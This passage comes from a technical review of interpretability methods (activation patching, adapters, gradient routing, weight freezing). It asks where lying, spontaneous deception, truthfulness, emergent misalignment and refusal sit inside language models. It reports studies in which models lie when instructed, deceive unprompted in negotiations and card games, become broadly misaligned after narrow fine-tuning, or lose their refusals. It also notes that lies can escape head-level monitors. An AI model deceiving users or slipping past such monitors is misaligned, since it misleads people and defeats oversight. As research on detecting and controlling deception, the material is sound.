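3. repeats the corrupted run, but replaces one component's activation with the recorded one and lets later components respond;
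4. measures how far the answer moves back towards the honest one.

This tests whether the component can restore honesty. To test whether it can break honesty, the researcher copies the activation the other way, from the lying run into the honest one. The usual score is:

normalized effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the probability of the correct answer is 0.90 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, and patching the corrupted run raises it to 0.70. The effect is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, so the patch restored three-quarters of the difference. If patching the clean run lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, the formula gives 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. This means a quarter of the difference remains, so the patch removed three-quarters of it.

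Patching in the two directions can give different results. If the model lies only when two heads are both in their lying state, restoring either head to its honest state stops the lie, but copying one head's lying state into an honest run does not cause one. If either head can produce the lie alone, the results are reversed.

Medium-sized effects are hard to interpret when the score is accuracy on true-or-false questions. If accuracy is 95% when the model is honest and 5% when it lies, an effect of 0.5 corresponds to 50% accuracy, so the patched model may be guessing rather than answering honestly or lying.

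### Instructed lying in Llama 2

Campbell and colleagues copied activations from honest runs into lying runs, five attention layers at a time, over the last 25 tokens of the prompt. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. Then, on 50 statements, they patched all but one of the 320 heads in those layers, leaving out a different head each time. Leaving out any one of 46 heads (0.9% of the model's heads) lowered accuracy. Patching only those 46 on the full set of science facts gave 83% accuracy, compared with 64% for all 320, perhaps because some of the other heads work against the honest answer.

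They tested the same 46 heads on other topics and lying prompts. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

| Instruction and topic | Honest run | Lying run | Lying run, patched | Honest run, patched | Share restored | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the wrong answer (science facts) | 96.2 | 4.4 | 83.0 | 19.5 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
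| Always give the wrong answer (companies) | 98.4 | 3.1 | 72.1 | 9.3 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Manipulate the user (companies) | 98.4 | 1.6 | 60.5 | 3.9 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Answer deceptively (companies) | 98.4 | 2.3 | 97.7 | 95.3 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

The first row uses the prompts and topic that the researchers used to choose the heads, and both effects are large. The last two rows differ only in the wording of the instruction, but their results differ sharply, so testing one prompt would have given a misleading idea of what the heads do. When the model was told to answer deceptively, patching honest activations into the 46 heads almost completely restored honesty, but copying their activations from a lying run into an honest one did almost nothing. Under that prompt, lying must also depend on something outside these heads. When the model was told to manipulate the user, copying the lying activations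 was enough to produce the lie, but patching in the honest ones left much of the lying in place.

Campbell and colleagues also trained probes to detect from each attention head whether a statement is true. Up to about layer 23, many probes trained on honest runs also worked on lying runs. In later layers, some were only 10% accurate on lying runs, so they usually gave the opposite of the right answer. This suggests that, when lying, the model first estimates whether a statement is true and then reverses the result.

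The late probes might instead be detecting the word the model is about to output. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that probes could predict whether two newer models would answer "True" or "False" under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal could reflect truth, intent or only the answer token.

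### Lying heads in newer models

Open-ended questions avoid part of this difficulty, because the model has to invent a falsehood instead of swapping two words. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B to lie when asked questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" They then zeroed attention heads one by one, each time choosing the head whose removal reduced lying most. Removing 12 of the 1,024 heads reduced the rate of false answers to about the model's error rate on such questions when it isn't lying.

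Much of the computation for lying took place at the formatting tokens between the question and the reply, where refusal also seems to form. Blocking attention at different depths showed that information about the subject of the question reached these tokens around layer 10, and information about words such as "lie" reached them around layers 11 and 12. The result then passed to the last token around layer 13. When Huan and colleagues disabled the MLPs at the formatting tokens in roughly the first 15 layers, the model often answered truthfully.

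A head that carries all instructions, including the instruction to lie, would also pass these tests, because a model that never receives the instruction to lie just answers the question. Removing the same 12 heads and asking the model to answer in French or in rhyme would show whether the heads are specific to lying.

*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the changes in a model's activations when it lies are specific to dishonesty. It measured the direction separating true from false statements at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, in both honest and lying runs. The directions from the two kinds of run were almost parallel in the early layers, perpendicular in the middle layers and nearly opposite by the end. The direction separating left from right rotated in a similar way when the model had to describe an object's position from another person's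 viewpoint, a task that involves no dishonesty.

Copying average activations from lying runs into honest ones changed the model's answers and produced the rotation. A few middle-layer heads accounted for most of both effects, while patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect. But Yang and colleagues patched heads only in the lying task. Patching the same middle-layer heads in the viewpoint task would show whether they specifically support lying or help with any task where the model must transform an answer before giving it.

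Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for attention heads shared between lying and sycophancy in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked the heads once by comparing prompts where a user states a right or a wrong belief, and again by comparing true and false statements with no user opinion. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads appeared in both rankings. Setting the shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on isolated statements went from 69% to 70%.

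Removing heads made the model less honest in Pandey's experiment but more honest in Huan and colleagues'. The heads Pandey removed appear to carry a signal that a statement is wrong, which helps the model resist the user. Those that Huan and colleagues removed seem to help the model replace a true answer with a false one. Calling both sets "lying heads" would be confusing.

Pandey also calls the contrast between true and false statements "factual lying", although it measures whether the model detects an error. When models were explicitly told to lie, the overlap with sycophancy was lower, between 25% and 74% in seven models. Qwen3-8B provides little evidence that factual accuracy survives ablation, because it scored 50% both before and after, which is what guessing would produce on a true-or-false test.

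In the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, patching the shared heads restored the behavior, but ablating them did not reliably remove it. Pandey attributes this to redundancy.

### Lies that nobody asked for

Developers worry mostly about models that deceive without being told to, and these lies differ from instructed ones at least in how often they occur. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9% of cases when it had only an incentive and in 88% when instructed. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rates were 53% and 86%. The instructed prompts also included a deceptive role and worked examples, so the increase doesn't come from the instruction alone.

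*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B with spontaneous deception, which was elicited by incentives. During the replies, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.01 by chance. A classifier trained on instructed deception detected spontaneous deception with 89% accuracy, close to the 93% of one trained on spontaneous examples. But a classifier trained on instructed replies to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

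Steering also transferred between instructed and spontaneous deception, though less well from spontaneous to instructed. A judge model scored how much each reply omitted, from 0 to 100. For spontaneous omissions, subtracting the direction derived from instructed deception lowered the average score from 50 to 17, about as well as the direction derived from spontaneous deception did (14). For instructed fabrications, the average score fell from 93 to 7 with the instructed direction and to 38 with the spontaneous one.

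The directions that steered deception best came from the last token of the prompt, even though a classifier at that token could barely predict whether a spontaneous reply would be deceptive (53% accuracy). The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception were almost perpendicular there, yet each could steer the other kind of deception. These results come from one model.

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) used activation patching to study unprompted deception. They put four reasoning models in five situations that rewarded deception, including a card game where players can bluff, a used-car sale and a salary negotiation. The rules or hidden facts of each situation determined whether a reply counted as deceptive, so no judge was needed.

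To find where a model became committed to deceiving, they cut off its written reasoning after a given sentence and generated 50 continuations. If 10 of the 50 were deceptive before a sentence was added and 30 were after, that sentence raised the rate from 20% to 60%. They called any rise of more than 30 percentage points a commitment point.

At these points, they copied head activations from an honest continuation into the deceptive one. They selected the heads using only the card game, choosing between 0.8% and 8.3% of each model's heads. In the other four situations, patching these heads lowered the deceptive sentence's average probability per token by 31% to 77%, depending on the model. Patching random heads usually lowered it by less than 15%. Copying activations from unrelated deceptive sentences had a smaller effect than copying them from honest ones, so the honest information itself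 seems to matter.

This is the best evidence here that a small set of heads affects unprompted deception in several settings. But making one deceptive sentence less likely doesn't show that the model will be honest, since it can deceive using different words. When Merrill and Srivastava steered the heads in one model and let it continue, deception fell only from 63% to 52%, though they steered just the first 50 tokens. Between 16% and 58% of deceptive replies had a commitment point, depending on the model, and the patching results don't cover the rest. In another situation, where the model guides someone through a maze, Merrill and Srivastava counted any move off the shortest path as deceptive, so some of the "deception" may be poor navigation.

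Instructed lies are a reasonable source of candidate directions and attention heads, but a poor substitute for testing lies the model tells without instruction. Huan and colleagues showed that removing the attention heads they had identified stopped instructed lies. They used steering instead for a salesperson agent that had only an incentive to lie, so we don't know whether the same heads matter there.

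### Tracing a fact and editing it

Even if patching correctly finds where information passes through a model, that may not be the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tests causal tracing, which creates the corrupted run by adding random noise to the words that name a subject. In one example, a model completes a sentence about the location of the Space Needle, and the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researchers then restore activations from the clean run, a few layers at a time, and measure how much of the probability returns.

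They did this for 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. They also edited each fact at different layers with ROME, a method that makes a small change to one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, editing should work best at layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

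Part of the reason may be that tracing had little variation to predict, since ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But the researchers found the same lack of relationship with other editing methods, and only a modest relationship when they designed the editing to resemble tracing as closely as possible.

### Patching a dormant route

Patching can also point to a place that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch a direction or other subspace instead of a whole component. It can happen even in a network with three hidden units whose output is 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3.

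| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| False statement | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| False statement, patched | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Unit 3 produces the output. Unit 1 varies with the statement but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output, but it is always zero, so it is dormant.

The experimenter patches the direction that points equally along units 1 and 2. The sum of these units is 1 in the true run and −1 in the false run, so the patch raises it by 2, adding 1 to each unit. This activates unit 2 for the first time and changes the output from −1 to 1. The normalized effect is a perfect 1, although the direction combines a unit that has no effect on the output with one that the network never uses.

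Makelov and colleagues found such cases in language models that copied names and recalled facts. They also linked the effect to edits like ROME's, which may help explain why researchers can edit a fact in places where tracing finds little of it.

One possible check is to patch the direction's disconnected and dormant parts separately. In the example, patching unit 1 or unit 2 alone has no effect. But Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in a published reply that good explanations can fail this kind of test, and that the illusions found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

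The same three units illustrate the first argument. We can write the direction of unit 3, which really does produce the output, as a sum of two perpendicular parts:

(0, 0, 1) = ⅓(1, −1, 2) + ⅓(−1, 1, 1)

The first part is disconnected because moving along it changes the output by 0 × 1 + 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. The second part is dormant because the activations are always (1, 0, 1) or (−1, 0, −1), and neither has a component along it. The real route therefore also counts as an illusion under this definition.

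We can tell the two apart in this example because we treat the three units as the network's real parts. The residual stream has no agreed parts, so a patching result there needs support from other evidence, such as which components write to the direction in normal runs. This problem applies less directly to Campbell and colleagues and to Merrill and Srivastava, who copied the whole output of each head. Luikham's steering results are more vulnerable to it, because a direction that controls deception from a token with almost no readable signal might work through a dormant route.

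### Several circuits for one behavior

Even when every patch works as intended, the usual tests may also fail to single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could check every possible circuit, meaning every set of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output.

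In a network with only six hidden neurons, researchers found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Many of these circuits must overlap, but each is a different answer to where the network computes XOR.

The researchers then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for computing XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The other checks for "A but not B" and for "B but not A". For each algorithm, they looked for neurons whose activations matched the intermediate steps, so that changing a step in the algorithm and patching the matching neurons always gave the same output. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total, in different parts of the network.

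A large language model might have fewer equally good explanations for a complex behavior than this network has for XOR, or it might have far more, and nobody can check every circuit to find out. Campbell and colleagues found 46 heads and Huan and colleagues found 12, each using a single search procedure. Another search might find a different set that passes the same test, as happened when Yu and colleagues repeated their search for refusal circuits. To check this for lying, a researcher could exclude the first set of heads, repeat the search, and see whether a second set also works.

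Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers might accept several explanations as long as each one predicts or controls the behavior. That standard is enough for stopping a model from lying when asked to, since any set of heads that achieves this will do, but it isn't enough for detecting lies, because a lie could pass through heads that the monitor doesn't cover.

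## Training an adapter at a chosen location

Patching identifies heads that carry a behavior, but another search might find different ones. It seems a stronger test to choose a site in advance, train an adapter there with the rest of the model frozen, and see whether the behavior appears. If a model becomes truthful after changes to only 16 attention heads, those changes were evidently enough, and the natural inference is that truthfulness sits in those heads.

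A weakness of this inference is that training may lower the loss by building something at the site that the original model never had there. Training can therefore violate subtractivity, the assumption from the study of brain injury that an intervention adds no new mechanisms. Ablation mostly avoids this problem because it removes something from the model.

A tiny adapter can also have a large effect while storing little information. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), a rank-1 adapter for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct recovered 73–90% of the reasoning performance of full fine-tuning with about 0.03% as many trainable parameters. The model's knowledge of mathematics is surely in its other weights, and the adapter changes how the model uses that knowledge.

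### The rank-1 update

Rank 1 is the smallest possible LoRA adapter. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + baᵀ, where training chooses the vectors a and b. If o is the input to the matrix, the new output is:

(W + baᵀ)o = Wo + (aᵀo)b

The adapter adds the vector b multiplied by aᵀo, a number that depends on the input o. Suppose a = (1, −1) and b = (0, 3). For the input (2, 1), aᵀo is 1, so the adapter adds (0, 3). For (1, 2) it subtracts (0, 3), and for (2, 2) it adds nothing. Ordinary steering would add the same vector in all three cases.

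Trained adapters may make little use of their ability to add different vectors at different tokens. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained adapters in a single layer of Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always choosing the safer of two options. These adapters had rank 64, so they could have added many different vectors. The researchers compared the vectors added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the battle of Trafalgar, and found that nearly all lay along one line. A constant vector extracted from the adapter often had a similar effect, but less reliably.

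In another experiment, they trained a constant vector to make the model take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. This worked on new prompts of the same kind. Because the vector was the same with and without the trigger, something else in the network must have been detecting the trigger. When the researchers restored the original attention queries at the last token in every layer, the behavior disappeared, which suggests that existing attention heads were responsible. The conditional part of the behavior therefore depended on components that training had not changed.

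### Truthfulness heads in Alpaca-7B

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known claim about where truthfulness sits. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For each attention head in LLaMA-7B, they trained a probe on the head's output at the last token to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best was 83.3% accurate.

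They then steered only the heads with the most accurate probes. They added ασθ to each of these heads' outputs, where θ is the direction from false to true answers, σ is the spread of activations along it, and α sets the strength. This raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, by Wang and Veitch, replicates this setup in Alpaca-7B with 16 of the model's 1,024 heads. Steering all the heads had worked no better than steering the 16, which suggested that the 16 had a special role in truthfulness. Wang and Veitch first strengthened this evidence by comparing them with 16 random sets of 16 heads, each steered by the same method at various strengths. Steering the original heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

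But this comparison is somewhat biased against the random heads. The method computes each head's steering vector from the same activations it uses to rank the heads, so a head with a poor probe also gets a noisy vector. The random heads may have failed because their vectors were noisy.

To separate the two explanations, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find at each site. They arranged the data as pairs, each with a question x, a true answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻. If R⁺ is the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of the true answer, and R⁻ is the same factor for the false one, the loss on each pair is:

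[log(R⁺/R⁻) − 1/(2τ)]²

The setting τ determines how far training should separate the answers. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, which means making the true answer about 148 times (e⁵) more likely, relative to the false one, than it was before training. The fixed target helps keep training from pushing the answers apart without limit.

They also had to confine the adapter to chosen heads. In each layer, every head's output passes through its own block of the output matrix, W_h, before it joins the residual stream. Wang and Veitch replaced the adapter's b with Wb, which splits into one term per head:

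Wb = W₁b₁ + W₂b₂ + … + W₃₂b₃₂

Setting b_h to zero for all unchosen heads restricts the edit to the chosen ones. The table summarizes the results, scored as truthfulness multiplied by informativeness.

| Heads edited | Original steering method | Trained edit |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 with the best probes | Clear improvement | About as good as editing every head |
| 16 at random | Often no noticeable effect | Often just as good |
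| 1 at random | Not reported | As good at 5 of 24 heads |

The same random sets had done badly under the original method. None of the five successful single heads had a particularly accurate probe.

"Editing every head" here means training rank-1 adapters on the attention output matrices of all layers. Wang and Veitch describe this as tuning the full model, but it does not change the MLPs or most other weights, so its results may not be the best the model could achieve.

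The edits are also only partly local, because the restriction applies to b, which determines where the edit writes, but not to a, which reads the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit at a random head could therefore use information about truth from another head that contains more of it. The result shows that editing at a random head can be a good way to control truthfulness, but not that the head itself contains much information about truth.

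### From control to location

An adapter trained on an attention head can control truthfulness even if the head played no part in it before. Training only has to find an output from the head that changes how later layers behave.

The Bayesian calculation that Davies applies to double dissociations also works here. If truthfulness were located in one head, a trained edit there would presumably succeed. But edits also succeeded at 21% of heads picked at random, so success multiplies the odds that a given head is the location by at most 1/0.21, or about 4.8. If all 1,024 heads were equally plausible beforehand, the odds rise from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 200. For sets of 16 heads, where random choices often did as well as the original set, success provides almost no evidence.

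The edits provide no evidence that truthfulness is redundant and sits in all five successful heads, since they don't show what any of those heads did before training. Ablating the heads in the original model would be a better test. Such redundancy would also contradict a localization claim, which says that other parts do not implement the behavior.

The original 16 heads may still have a special role. After training, they kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which test whether a model assigns a higher probability to a true answer than to the false ones in a fixed list. A model can pass this test and still write something false, because the answer it would write on its own may be more probable than any on the list. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows" rather than for what it writes, though they caution that their evidence isn't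 rigorous. They also point out that monitoring such heads would not reliably track truthfulness, because a change elsewhere in the model can alter its answers.

The same caution applies to maps of where a method places its edits. *Steer2Edit* (2026), which converts steering vectors into rank-1 weight changes, placed most of its changes for safety and truthfulness in a small number of attention heads, and spread most of those for shorter reasoning across many MLP neurons. This contrast shows only where one procedure made changes. To learn whether those heads matter more than others, one would have to train equally good edits elsewhere.

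### Comparing layers

Training an adapter successfully at one site is weak evidence that the behavior sits there, but some sites may work consistently better than others. In the Gemma experiments, a single-layer adapter placed at around layers 20 to 30 did as well as adapters in all layers at teaching the model to choose risky or safe options. Early layers worked best for teaching it a numerical function hidden behind a code name.

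On that function task, adapters in all layers failed the main test, which asked the model to describe the function it had learned, while single-layer adapters in the early and middle layers passed. Wang and colleagues think the smaller adapters avoided overfitting. Because a restricted adapter can succeed where an unrestricted one fails, the difference between their results doesn't measure how much of the behavior sits at the chosen site. Steering vectors trained for the same function at the same layer, but with different random seeds, also had low similarity to one another, so even training at a single layer produced the behavior in different ways.

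The best layer to train may depend on the training algorithm. *Dominant-Layer ZO* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained one layer of Llama-2-7B at a time with two kinds of algorithm. Ordinary training computes the slope of the loss for every weight, while zeroth-order training shifts the weights by small random amounts and measures how the loss changes.

Under zeroth-order training, training most layers individually improved performance little or not at all, while training layer 1 alone matched or beat training the whole model. On one reasoning task, only 4 of the 32 layers helped. Under ordinary training on the same tasks, most layers produced clear improvements and no single layer was consistently best. An experimenter who used only the zeroth-order method would have found what looked like a sharply defined location.

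The same layer worked best on all three tasks (classification, multiple choice and writing an answer), so it is unlikely to be the location of any one skill. In Qwen3-8B, it was layer 6. In both models, it was the first layer with extremely large activations, and in Llama-2-7B, random changes there strongly affected the loss. The layer was a good place for this algorithm to get a signal.

The number of layers that receive adapters also matters. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) selected layers using a short calibration run, then trained adapters in those layers on Chinese instructions. With 12 of 36 layers, the selected set had a prediction error (perplexity) 25% lower than a random set. The reported gap of 4.10 implies scores of about 12.3 for the selected set and 16.4 for the random one, compared with 5.75 for adapters in all 36 layers. The selected layers were better than random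 ones but far from sufficient to match the full set. The method's advantage necessarily disappears at 36 layers, where every selection is the same.

Researchers should compare a restricted adapter with one of the same size elsewhere in the model. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained two adapters to correct AI agents' mistakes, one unrestricted and one confined to layers that causal tests had picked out. In a Qwen model, these were layers 24 to 31. The restricted adapter had 3.3 million trainable parameters, compared with 15 million for the unrestricted one, and its intervention burden was only slightly higher (0.225 versus 0.205). Results were mixed across five model families. Training an adapter on eight other layers would show whether the causal tests had found a good location or whether eight layers are usually enough regardless of location.

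Location seems to matter for some behaviors. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to make choices for 100 fictional characters with randomly generated preferences. For example, a character choosing a washing machine might care twice as much about noise as about price. The models never saw these preferences stated. The researchers then asked the models to report how much weight they gave each attribute, and checked whether the reports matched their choices.

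When the researchers trained all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, the model learned to make the right choices but could not report its preferences accurately. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate, and its choices remained good. Another test indicated that the improvement didn't come from training fewer parameters. The researchers suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference in layers early enough for its existing mechanisms for describing things to use it.

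This experiment is more informative than most because it compares two behaviors, choosing and reporting, that depend on the same learned preferences. Adapters at both early and late sites could produce the choices, so the choices are little evidence of where the preferences are stored. The model's reports of its preferences, which it was not trained to give, did depend on that location. This matters for honesty research because a model may misreport its preferences due to where training stored them, without any tendency to deceive.

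### Broad misalignment from a rank-1 adapter

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In 2025, Turner and colleagues produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. That one adapter can cause such broad misalignment might seem to show that alignment sits where the adapter was placed.

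In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a rank-1 adapter in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained it on risky financial advice, then asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each. A judge model counted a reply as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Misalignment rose sharply, but they saw no strong effect on a standard test of harmful requests. The adapter had therefore changed how the model answered harmless questions without much changing its refusals.

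They also found that the effect depended on superficial features of the data. Training on forty examples of good financial advice seemed to reverse the misalignment, and more bad advice then failed to bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the answers were of similar length, the rapid reversal largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. The first result was therefore mostly evidence about answer length rather than the adapter's location.

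A rank-1 adapter has so little capacity that it probably amplifies something already present. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found evidence for this in the Qwen2.5 family. They computed a direction that separated one model's misaligned replies from its aligned ones, then added it to a second model that shared only its original pretraining with the first. This made 2.83% of the second model's replies misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing the direction from a misaligned model lowered its rate of misaligned replies from 21% to 10%. The direction accounts for part of the behavior and appears to predate any safety training.

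Drake and Eberstadt also varied the rank of the adapter while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. The share of broadly misaligned replies fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. In a separate comparison, training all the weights on the same data gave 0.3%. They suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training uses the existing direction instead, which helps somewhat with the task but also affects everything else.

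This finding complicates the use of adapter restriction, because the restriction can help create the behavior it was supposed to locate. The finding may not be general. The smaller Qwen models showed no such decline, since their rates were low at every rank. Training all the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model on openly harmful medical advice, instead of insecure code, produced misalignment in about 22% of replies.

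Different training runs may still rely on some of the same components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads in three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by how much they contributed to a misalignment direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in every version. The adapters may act through a shared mechanism, or these heads may write strongly to the residual stream whatever the training. Repeating the ranking in versions trained on harmless data would help distinguish these explanations.

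### Networks with a known location

In most models nobody knows where a behavior sits, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found the right place. One solution is to train a network so that a capability forms at a known site. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) does this by controlling which parts of the network each training example can change.

The network computes its output as usual, but when training works backwards through it to calculate updates, the experimenter multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. A mask value of 1 lets the update through, and 0 blocks it. Cloud and colleagues tested this in a small network that compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They sent updates from digits 0–4 through one half of the numbers and updates from 5–9 through the other. A separate decoder that saw only the 5–9 half could reconstruct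 those digits but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

They also trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, directing updates for 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. They then removed those neurons. The table shows how much the model's prediction loss rose, both immediately after the removal and after brief retraining on ordinary text and two virology examples.

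| Text | After removal | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Virology, ignoring the 20 chosen tokens | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| Ordinary web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

The lasting loss was mostly in virology, and it extended beyond the chosen tokens. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once a region has learned something useful for a topic, the model uses it on related text too, so there is less need to learn the same thing elsewhere. But immediately after removal, performance on ordinary text worsened even more than performance on virology. The model had learned much of its virology in that region, but the region was not dedicated to virology, so it would be a poor ground truth for testing a method that looks for dedicated components.

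In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made the separation cleaner by switching the chosen region off while the model trains on some of the ordinary data, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. In a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish.

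To measure how much Spanish was learned outside the Spanish region, the researchers left some Spanish text unlabeled, so that it could update any part of the network, and then removed the region. After training on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens, the rest of the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% as many. This leakage was smaller in larger models. We can therefore be fairly confident about where the model's knowledge of Spanish is located.

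Shilov and colleagues then turned off all masking and measured how strongly Spanish and English examples would update each part of this network, relative to the size of that part's weights. They wanted to explain why so little leaked, but they also, in effect, tested a localization method. Spanish examples mainly affected the Spanish region and English examples mainly affected the rest, so this measure would have correctly located the Spanish region.

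It was worse at showing what the other weights don't do. Spanish examples would have updated them almost as strongly as English ones, even though removing the Spanish region had shown that they contained very little Spanish. The researchers suggest the direction of an update matters as well as its size. The SNIP score, which Wei and colleagues used to find safety weights, also relies on the size of gradients, so it needs testing on a network like this.

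Experimenters could also use such networks to test adapter restriction. They could remove the Spanish region, train adapters at various other sites, and record how much Spanish text each needed before the model could write Spanish again. The amount of training is more informative than success alone, since a model can learn Spanish afresh. After Shilov and colleagues removed a biology region from a model trained on Wikipedia, restoring the original performance took 92 million tokens of biology text, as many as a model needed when its training data had excluded biology and related subjects. When they used a standard unlearning method instead, 13 million tokens were enough, presumably because much of the knowledge was still there. Wang and Veitch's edits needed only 6,560 pairs of answers, which suggests that the edits drew on abilities Alpaca already had.

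A double dissociation needs at least two known locations. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a suitable design, with a core MLP in each layer for general knowledge and a smaller module for each specialized kind of data. An experimenter could remove one module at a time and check whether methods such as patching and pruning scores find the matching pattern of lost capabilities. A method that failed on this network would be hard to trust on an ordinary one. Success would be weaker evidence, because behaviors in ordinary models may be far more spread out.

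A capability's location is less certain when researchers move it after a model has learned it. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked with models whose MLPs consist of many separate experts, only a few of which process each token. They added new experts, trained them on hazardous material, and trained the original experts to handle ordinary text without the new ones. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the new experts lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions by 48.4 points and changed general knowledge scores by less than 3 points. But some hazardous knowledge remained in the original experts and in weights that this training never changed, so a method that pointed to those places would not be wrong.

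## Freezing parts and filtering updates during fine-tuning

If refusal sits in one part of a network, a developer should be able to freeze that part, train everything else, and still have a model that refuses. Ablation tests whether a behavior needs a component, while freezing tests whether leaving the component unchanged is enough to preserve the behavior. Freezing is a demanding test because training can still change the weights that feed into the frozen component and the weights that process its output.

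### Freezing the top safety weights in Llama 2

Besides pruning Llama-2-7B-chat, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions and answers. They then repeated the training, freezing a larger share of the weights each time, starting with those that scored highest for safety. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests the model failed to refuse afterwards, as judged by phrase matching.

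| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 9.6% | 52 | 92 | 94 |
| 19.2% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 28.8% | 38 | 91 | 94 |
| 48.1% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67.3% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

After training on 10 examples, freezing two-thirds of the weights cut failures from 53 to 23. After training on 100, the same freeze cut them only from 94 to 89, and freezing nearly half the weights made no difference.

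Even the success with 10 examples is hard to attribute to the location of the frozen weights. Freezing any two-thirds of a model's weights leaves fewer for training to change, and the table has no comparison that froze the same share at random. The frozen weights were also the ones that scored highest for safety, many of which matter for ordinary answers too, rather than the small safety-only set from the pruning experiments.

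### A new route or a mistaken location

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. If so, the frozen weights still do what they did before, but the model has learned to answer harmful requests without them. Alternatively, the frozen weights may have been only part of the mechanism, and training damaged the rest. The scores could easily have missed weights that matter only in combination. In an intermediate case, like the imaginary ten-layer model, training creates no new pathway, but refusal fails because training broke the old one at an unfrozen point.

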